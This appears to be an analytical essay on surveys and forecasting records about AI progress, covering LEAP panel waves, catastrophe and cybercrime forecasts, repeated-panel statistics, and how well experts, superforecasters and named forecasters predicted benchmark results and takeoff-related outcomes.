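| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
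| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The figures cover every way AI might cause this, including misaligned systems, accidents, war and deliberate misuse, so the rise from 2% to 10% is not an estimate of misuse risk alone.

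The panel also considered smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of such a disaster by 2050 and the median expert gave 62%, although superforecasters had been less worried than experts about catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the likely causes, followed by military systems. They named people deliberately using AI as a weapon less often, about as often as transport accidents.

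The cybercrime forecasts come much closer to measuring misuse because they cover losses from deliberate crimes reported to the FBI, but they still include crimes that don't involve AI. The $24 billion difference between the two worlds in 2031 is a better guide than either total to how much the experts think rapid progress would add to these losses, if the worlds don't differ in other important ways.

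The median expert expected reported cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than in recent years, by about 22% a year if AI progressed rapidly and 14% if it did not. Losses had doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, growing by about 27% a year. At that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. But the experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion if AI progressed rapidly.

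### Do fears about takeoff and misuse go together?

No published study appears to have measured whether experts who expect a fast takeoff also expect more misuse. In LEAP, the median expert expected more harm of both kinds if AI progressed rapidly, and forecasters explained that fast progress would leave less time to adapt. These answers show how experts think progress and harm are connected, but they don't show whether the people who consider rapid progress likely are the ones who most fear misuse.

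An expert who doubts that progress will be rapid can still worry more about misuse than one who expects it to be, even if both believe that rapid progress would multiply the risk by five. For example, one expert might give rapid progress an 80% chance and put misuse risk at 0.1% with slow progress and 0.5% with rapid progress. Another might give rapid progress only a 10% chance but put the two risks at 1% and 5%. Their overall estimates of misuse risk would be 0.42% and 1.4%, so the second expert's estimate would be more than three times as high.

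Expecting a fast takeoff could correlate either positively or negatively with concern about misuse. Someone impressed by AI's abilities might expect it both to improve itself and to be a capable assistant to criminals. But someone who expects a fast takeoff inside a few companies might think those companies will keep their strongest models to themselves, leaving criminals with weaker ones. The totals from AI Impacts' 2023 survey show that at least a fifth of researchers were seriously concerned about misuse but doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. The two opinions therefore don't match perfectly, though they could still be strongly correlated.

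The Forecasting Research Institute could probably calculate a rough answer from data it already has. It asks the same LEAP members about the speed of AI progress and about cybercrime, so it could check whether those who expect rapid progress also forecast higher losses within each scenario. Comparing overall forecasts would be misleading, because anyone who thinks rapid progress increases crime will forecast more crime if they expect rapid progress. Even a correlation within scenarios would not show how opinions on misuse relate to opinions on takeoff itself, because LEAP's scenarios describe how capable AI will be in 2030.

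## Asking the same people again

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which AI Impacts' respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved 13 years closer. AI Impacts drew a new sample each time, so the surveys don't show how many researchers changed their minds. A field's average opinion can also move because newcomers with different opinions replace members who retire with theirs unchanged. Only changes of mind would be evidence that people don't stay in their camps.

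### Converts and newcomers

If a field stays the same size, and s is the share of its members who remain from one survey to the next, then:

change in the average = s × (average change among those who stay) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' average − leavers' average)

Suppose 30% of a field expects a fast takeoff in one survey and 42% in the next, and 70% of its members stay between the two. Newcomers could account for the whole rise if 60% of them expected a fast takeoff, compared with 20% of the people they replaced (0.3 × 40 = 12 points). If newcomers instead held the same views as the people they replaced, the share expecting a fast takeoff must have risen by about 17 points among those who stayed. The two surveys would give the same results in both cases.

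The physicist Max Planck thought that new truths become accepted mainly because their opponents die and a new generation grows up used to them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this idea in the life sciences. They compared the narrow subfields of 452 eminent scientists who had died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

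After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published about 9% more. Within five years, the extra papers had made up for the missing ones. Most of the extra papers came from people who had hardly worked in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. These papers built on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. A subfield could therefore take a new direction even if nobody already in it had changed their mind.

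The leading scientists don't seem to have kept outsiders away on purpose. Only six of the 452 had recently sat on a grant panel or edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the prospect of challenging someone so eminent was enough to deter outsiders. If the same happens in AI, a specialism could look more united than it would if everyone with a relevant opinion joined it.

The study is only a loose guide to AI. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, not opinions, and the newcomers' work did not necessarily contradict what came before. They also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and AI research depends heavily on a few companies with very expensive equipment. Planck's remark may not hold even for scientific revolutions, since earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept radical theories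 more slowly than novices. But replacement doesn't require anyone to die, because if a field doubles in size within a few years, at least half its members are newcomers, whatever the older ones believe.

### The first panel

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe was the first attempt to ask the same researchers about AI progress twice. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, received 84 replies, and could match 49 people's forecasts with their earlier ones. They also surveyed a new sample. The table gives the year by which each group, taken together, saw a 50% chance of human-level or high-level machine intelligence.

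| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 |
| A different sample each time | 2058 | 2060 |

At face value, these figures show how newcomers can hide a change of mind. The people who answered twice put their date 14 years later the second time, while the date for the field as a whole hardly changed, as if newcomers with earlier dates had offset the shift.

The data don't support that story very well. The 14-year shift was not statistically significant overall, and it seems to depend on how Zhang and colleagues asked the question. It was significant among people who gave probabilities for fixed dates (p = 0.03) but not among those who gave dates for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). A real change of opinion should have appeared in both groups. The new sample was also asked about an easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better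 than a typical paid worker. The panel kept AI Impacts' stricter definition, which covers every task. An easier milestone should come sooner, so people in the new samples could have grown somewhat more cautious even though their date held steady.

The 49 were also not quite typical, because the date they forecast in 2016 was already four years later than the full sample's. Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers should follow larger groups for longer.

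They also found evidence against a camp of all-round optimists. Researchers in 2019 expected 13 of 18 specific achievements sooner than researchers had in 2016. For example, the 2019 group gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier forecasts. Yet those who expected such achievements early were no more likely than others to expect human-level AI early. Each person forecast only three achievements, so a weak link between the two expectations could have gone unnoticed, but a strong one should have been visible among nearly 300 people.

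### LEAP's eighth wave

The best evidence on whether individual experts change their minds comes from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the first question put to the panel twice. The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered it in the summer of 2025 and again about nine months later, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

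The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, measured on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Participants assigned a probability to each level, from which the institute calculated each person's expected level.

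| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

Superforecasters, who had been the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament, began about midway between the public and the experts and ended much closer to the experts. The institute compared the same people over time, so newcomers can't explain the shift. Both groups moved in the same direction, as you would expect if they started from different priors and saw the same evidence.

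The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. These percentages appear to combine experts and superforecasters, so they can't show whether superforecasters were more willing than experts to change their minds. They mostly describe the experts, who must make up at least 204 of the 264 participants because LEAP began with only 60 superforecasters.

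The 74% counted as stable could have changed their answers by as much as one level, which is a large change on this scale. It is nearly three times the original gap between the two groups, so a superforecaster could have moved from one group's average to well beyond the other's and still have counted as stable. To rise by a whole level, someone would have to do something like move half of their probability from credit cards to agriculture. Around 69 people changed by more than one level in nine months, about 40 upwards and 29 downwards. Either many experts don't hold their views firmly or their answers contain a lot of noise.

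Judging by the same percentages, individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 levels. If that applies to both groups, each group's rise is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. The halving of the gap is less certain, because a difference of 0.19 or more between the two rises would occur about one time in seven even if both groups had really changed by the same amount. The superforecasters became more impressed by AI, but they may not have been catching up with the experts.

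The institute also looked at which level each person considered most likely. The share of experts who chose level 8 grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from level 7 (38%) to level 8 (43%). These figures can exaggerate changes of opinion, because someone who moves from 31% on level 7 and 30% on level 8 to the reverse is counted as switching levels even though their view has barely changed. The experts' increase could include both people who lowered their estimate from agriculture to electricity (level 8) and people who raised it from credit cards.

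About a third of the panel's original 399 experts and superforecasters are missing from the comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that the institute sought out prominent experts whom policymakers were likely to consult, so even the full panel was not a random sample of the field.

### Same averages, different histories

An average can rise while everyone keeps the same rank, or while the most and least sceptical people trade places. The four people in this table are imaginary.

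| | First answer | Second answer if everyone rises equally | Second answer if the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7.0 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Ben | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| Chloe | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Dev | 8.5 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Average | 7.75 | 7.95 | 7.95 |

In the first version of events, Ana is the most sceptical person both times, and a camp of sceptics could have survived even though it now expects more from AI, while in the second no camp could have survived. The full spread of answers in each wave would be the same in both versions, so publishing it would not show which one happened. LEAP's totals don't fully rule out either extreme, but a complete reversal is very unlikely because 74% of participants stayed within one level.

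Noise makes people look more changeable than they are. Suppose that nobody's opinion changed, but each answer differed from the person's real opinion by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.63 levels, because the person was tired or read the question differently. The difference between two answers from the same person would then have a standard deviation of about 0.9, and about 27% of people would appear to move by more than a level, close to LEAP's figure of 26%. Noise of that size would explain nearly all the large individual movements, but not the rise in the averages, because random errors cancel out in a group.

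Noise also makes people who give extreme answers seem to become more moderate, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Someone whose first answer is unusually low probably does rate AI's impact low, but probably also answered lower than their real opinion, an error they are unlikely to repeat. If 60% of the variation in answers reflects real opinion and the average is 8, people who first answer 6 will average 6.8 the next time, even if none of them has changed their mind. An analyst who sorted participants into sceptics and enthusiasts by their first answers would see both groups drift towards the middle, and might wrongly conclude that the camps were dissolving. Regression to the mean can't explain the superforecasters' rise, because the institute chose them for their forecasting records, not their first answers to this question.

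To find out how much people's opinions changed, an analyst would need each person's answers, linked across survey waves by an anonymous code. The correlation between the first and second answers would show how far people kept the same positions relative to one another. With only two waves, a low correlation could come from changing opinions or from noisy answers. A third wave can separate the two explanations. If opinions are fixed and only the answers are noisy, first-wave answers should correlate as strongly with the third wave as with the second, whereas if opinions drift, the correlation should weaken over time.

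For example, suppose the correlation is 0.64 between neighbouring waves and 0.51 between the first and third. If noise is equally large in every wave and unrelated from one to the next, the share of variation that reflects real opinion is 0.64 × 0.64 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.8. The correlation between the opinions themselves from one wave to the next would also be about 0.8, which is high but would still allow a good deal of movement over several years. The institute could do this calculation if it asked the panel its 2040 question a third time.

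### What LEAP has not asked twice

LEAP's repeated question measures how much people expect AI to change society by 2040, which is a poor proxy for how fast they expect takeoff to be. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily and spread widely might choose level 9, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2045 might choose level 7. Narayanan compares AI with electricity, which seems to match level 8, but he might choose a lower level for 2040 because he expects AI's large effects to take decades.

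The panel's fourth wave came closer to the dispute over takeoff. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that wave's questions were about the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. Asking those questions again would better test whether people keep their views on takeoff.

In the eighth wave, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts on two questions about capabilities. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming this happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median dates were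 2028 and 2030.

In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters' predicted date for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was five years later than the experts'. The two studies used different panels and different questions, so the replacement of panel members could again explain why superforecasters now give the earlier date. The three-year difference over AGI is also small compared with the uncertainty of the median expert, who gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

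The institute's posts on the next two waves report no repeated questions, but both provide baselines for later comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, in which panel members forecast economic growth in 2050. If AI progresses rapidly until 2030, the median expert expects growth of 5% a year in advanced economies and nearly 6% in developing ones, and gives a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will grow by at least 10%. Even Christiano's slow takeoff requires about 19% a year. The median expert therefore seems to doubt that AI able to match the best humans would produce such growth, at least in 2050. If the same people raised these forecasts sharply in a later wave, they would have changed their minds about takeoff as Christiano defines it.

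For misuse, the ninth wave's forecasts of cybercrime losses could serve the same purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many participants, in their written explanations, expected AI to increase fraud through deepfakes and personalised messages. Once the FBI publishes its figure for 2026, everyone on the panel will have seen the same evidence, and the institute could ask for new forecasts for 2031 to see who had changed their minds.

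Another team has already questioned the same experts about misuse more than once. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which MIT researchers consulted 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and then revised their answers. The category of weapons and cyberattacks appeared most often among their three greatest concerns, but only 26.8% of them chose it, which is a weak basis for a camp united by fear of misuse. Changes between the rounds would show how far experts respond to their peers, but not whether they keep their opinions when left alone for a year.

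### Forecasters who revise in public

Survey answers are usually anonymous, but some forecasters publish their own predictions and revisions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, 22 years later, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040, then 41 years away. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. All three reasoned from how many operations the human brain performs each second, but they did not all arrive at the same date.

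The AI Futures Project now publishes regular forecasts by named members of its team, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In 2025 they pushed back their dates for the arrival of powerful AI. Their 2026 update brought those dates slightly forward but also slowed the takeoff in their model, which is how fast AI would improve after that. They became a little more alarmed about the timing and a little less alarmed about the speed, which would not have happened if they had simply adjusted every number to suit a general feeling about AI.

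The 2026 update also includes a rare written record of one forecaster deferring to others. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the extra speed programmers gain from AI was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used a figure of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, who thought the growth was slower. This made the forecast more cautious, so deference within a like-minded group does not always make its members more extreme.

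Kokotajlo became more confident after three ways of predicting when AI would automate coding gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters would be. The team acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices without anyone noticing. Lifland instead adds time to his forecasts to allow for mistakes that nobody has found yet. In 2025 the team's model predicted a superhuman coder by the end of 2028, but Lifland chose 2030, which he now thinks is closer to the truth.

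Even these dated forecasts are hard to compare over time. The team has replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly less demanding milestone, which by itself would make the forecast date earlier. It also now states that its forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. Some members had already assumed this and others had not thought much about it, so part of any change in their published dates may come from answering a clearer question.

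## Forecasting records: who was right, and does it predict what they believe?

Named forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Lifland can check their predictions against events, as can survey participants whose forecasts have come due. If one side of the takeoff dispute had clearly foreseen the past few years, outsiders would have some reason to trust it about the next few. The records so far show that most people underestimated AI's capabilities, but they show much less clearly which side forecast better.

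### The 2022 tournament, three years later

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions settled by then. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four things AI later did.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
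|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance, but the experts gave them higher probabilities. The last column gives the likelihood ratios, which multiply to about 65. If the four results were independent, an observer who had trusted the two groups equally about AI would now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results are far from independent, because all of them depend on how quickly language models improved. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

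The experts' lead on AI may also come partly from a habit of expecting fast progress in their own field. Experts in climate technology were likewise more optimistic than superforecasters, but this made them less accurate in the two forecasts below. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

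Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

### What a correlation near zero can bear

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the calm participants can claim to be better forecasters in general. However, the test could easily have missed a moderate link between forecasting skill and beliefs about AI risk.

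Statisticians can work out how strong a correlation has to be before a study is likely to notice it. They first convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which in a sample of n people has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). To have an 80% chance of finding a significant result at the usual 5% level, z must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With all 169 participants, that means:

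z = 2.80 / √166 = 0.217, so r = 0.21

A study of this size would miss a correlation of 0.15 about half the time and a correlation of 0.10 about three-quarters of the time. The real sample was probably less informative, since half the experts had dropped out.

Luck weakens the test further, because a score based on 38 questions reflects both skill and chance. If s is the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill, the correlation the institute observes will on average be the true one multiplied by √s. If s is a quarter, for example, a substantial true correlation of 0.4 between skill and worry about AI would appear on average as 0.2, and the study would fail to detect it about one time in four.

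Many of the questions also did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome. Someone who gave 1% to a war that never came would score 0.0001, and someone who gave it 3% would score 0.0009, a difference of 0.0008. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% produce scores that differ by 0.12, about 150 times as much. A forecaster's total can therefore depend on a few surprising outcomes.

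Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and someone can be good at predicting the price of hydrogen without understanding language models. The more worried group did better on the four AI outcomes in the table. A correlation based on those four alone might well be positive, but they all reflect the same surprise, so they are not independent evidence.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't.

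### The olympiad forecasts of 2021

The one modest difference that Yudkowsky and Christiano found between their forecasts in 2021 has now been settled. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results, and Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had won.

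Yudkowsky's probability that an AI would win gold was twice Christiano's, so the win has a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky about 67% of their trust, and someone who had given him 20% should raise that to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and someone who had trusted them equally should have raised Christiano's share only to 52%. A forecaster who gives a surprising event a higher probability than others gains a lot of trust if it happens and loses little if it doesn't.

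Even doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky is probably too much. That calculation assumes the two percentages followed from the men's theories about AI, but Yudkowsky had said he would need to think more before giving a firm number, and Christiano had changed his after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Christiano at first endorsed the doubling, then added that it would be reasonable to update very little. One reader thought a 5% increase would be about right.

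Christiano had also said beforehand that a gold medal would count for less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, and that is what happened. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that both companies' models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

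The forecasts also bear on takeoff, because Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff (a very fast one) from 30% to 50%. Given his 8% forecast for the medal, this implies that he put the chance of gold at about 13% if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if it wasn't. His reason was that a win would suggest progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on the smooth improvement of machine learning. If the solved problems were already within AI's reach, as Epoch AI found, the medal is weaker evidence of a jump than he had expected.

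Christiano also listed what the bet would not test, including whether progress is smooth in crowded fields and whether investors will put large sums into useful AI before any intelligence explosion. His case for a slow takeoff rested on these claims. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had offered several predictions that he thought fit Christiano's theory better than his own. One was that quite ordinary programmers would earn $10 million a year, which Christiano didn't expect either.

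Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts were proportionally closer to each other than to that of the tournament's superforecasters, who a year later gave olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance. Christiano had given it 8%, and Yudkowsky twice that. Being a gradualist about takeoff didn't mean expecting little from AI, at least on this question.

### Good over one year, poor over five?

In LEAP's fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on its hard section in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

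A reader of the institute's post objected that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had each solved one. With so few problems, a model that solves five could plausibly have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. But *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole miss.

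An earlier survey did much better. It collected predictions about AI's progress over the coming year from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI later reviewed the forecasts with the survey's organisers.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
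| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The most obvious difference is the horizon. If a forecaster assumes that the odds of solving a problem double every year, but they triple, the forecast will be off by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 7.6 after five. But the horizon can't be the whole explanation, because the panel's forecast for 2026 had also failed before 2026 began. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasts about two years ahead were no clearly worse than forecasts for less than a year. That comparison stops well short of five years, so accuracy could still fall at longer horizons.

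The type of question also mattered. The panel was predicting a benchmark on which the best models had solved one problem in fifteen, so it had little trend to extrapolate. Respondents to the earlier survey were lucky in their timing, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The accurate overall median of 40% therefore combined one group whose median was too low with another whose median was too high.

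The participants also differed. LEAP recruits prominent experts, while most respondents to the earlier survey came through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of the survey's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. People who already expect fast progress will look like good forecasters when progress is fast. Isolating the effect of the horizon would require comparing one-year and five-year forecasts by the same people on the same benchmarks.

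Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to make higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups' average scores were almost the same, at −0.014 and 0.059 respectively (p = 0.39). From these figures, the true difference probably lies between 0.09 in favour of the first group and 0.24 in favour of the second. Leaderboard scores run from about −6 to 2. Some benchmark results were above the median forecasts and others were below, so neither faster nor slower expectations were consistently more accurate.

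This null result is more informative than the tournament's, because every benchmark question was about AI and the estimate is fairly precise. But it provides little evidence about sceptics, because nine in ten respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. The comparison is mostly between people who expected it within about five years and people who expected it within about fifteen.

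### Results from 2026

Later results were even further from what the experts on LEAP had expected. In the panel's first waves, the median expert forecast a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Todd reports that AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, a panel member, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and attributes the error partly to misreading how scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks negligible on a chart.

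Experts also gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. These seven problems are among the most famous in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

A year earlier, in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), forecasters with high estimates often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution to one of the problems was a year or a year and a half away. Those with low estimates tended to ignore or dismiss such statements from companies, and one cited the president of the institute that awards the prize, who thought AI was very far from contributing. The company's claim was nearly right about the date, although a competitor found a solution first. Company leaders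 may have known something that outsiders did not, as the theory of unequal access to evidence suggests, but one successful prediction is weak evidence for this.

Some of the low estimates had little to do with AI's abilities. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, and several forecasters thought this made an early date nearly impossible. They could have foreseen everything that happened and still given a low estimate.

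In the 2023 debate, the sceptics thought AI less likely to destroy humanity than the concerned participants did, but more likely to solve a problem of this kind by 2030. Their median forecast was 20%, compared with 10% for the concerned group. By the same calculation used for the olympiad, this result doubles the sceptics' credit, as the olympiad result doubled Yudkowsky's.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress most, AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He says that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

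Any scoring in 2026 is biased towards findings like these, because a forecast for 2030 can already have proved too low but can't prove too high until 2030. For example, the median expert on LEAP expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of American working hours and self-driving cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. If those forecasts were too high, we can't confirm it until then.

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions to avoid much of this problem, and they mostly erred the other way. For instance, it predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to roughly 75% in July 2026. They were grading their own work, but they published the individual predictions and results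 for others to check.

### Does faster progress favour a fast takeoff?

High scores support the theory of a fast takeoff only if they were more likely under that theory than under its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor, like the *AI 2027* team, had allowed for scores this high by 2027 or 2028, so a FrontierMath score of 94% in 2026 does little to favour either side. It counts more against forecasters who expected little progress, many of whom have published no position on takeoff.

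The theories differ over whether AI's own contribution to research will accelerate progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits a well-known 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used trends in computing power to estimate that AGI would arrive in the 2050s. Early in 2026 that date already looked about twenty years too late, even though self-improvement had "barely begun to have effects". AI therefore progressed faster than Cotra expected before self-improvement could have contributed much. That is a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but it doesn't show how fast AI would improve afterwards.

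Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's forecast of how much AI speeds up research on AI software, which bears directly on the loop. At the end of 2025 the speedup was behind the scenario's pace, mainly because they now thought it had been smaller at the start of that year than they had assumed. This early evidence went slightly against the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff, although METR's later finding about Anthropic points the other way. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project invites people to predict uplift as well as benchmark scores, so the results should test this part of the dispute more directly.

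In *AI 2027*, takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence lasts about a year. At 65% of that pace, it would last about a year and a half. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors get two years, from the middle of 2028 to the middle of 2030. They don't treat this estimate as final. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, a set of results and a method of grading them, but in February 2026 Kokotajlo's own median for takeoff was still about one year, while Lifland's was about two.

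### Errors about capability and errors about consequences

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do, but their errors about its effects are more mixed. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap came from the survey's outdated baseline. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI figures from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure, though, would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

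The same respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026. AI companies can earn twice as much as expected without visibly changing national statistics, because $30 billion is only about 0.1% of American output.

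Prieto found a similar division in 2023, in forecasts from Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no sign of bias overall. Prieto doubted that all of these measures were very informative about AI, since one was about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

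Narayanan's theory predicts that capabilities will advance faster than their economic effects, so this pattern fits it fairly well, except for the revenue. But it also fits the view of Yudkowsky, who expected the economy to keep growing at an ordinary rate until the very end. Christiano expects the economy to change before then, but he never said it would have done so by 2026. Ordinary growth so far is therefore consistent with both a slow takeoff and a sudden one that hasn't started.

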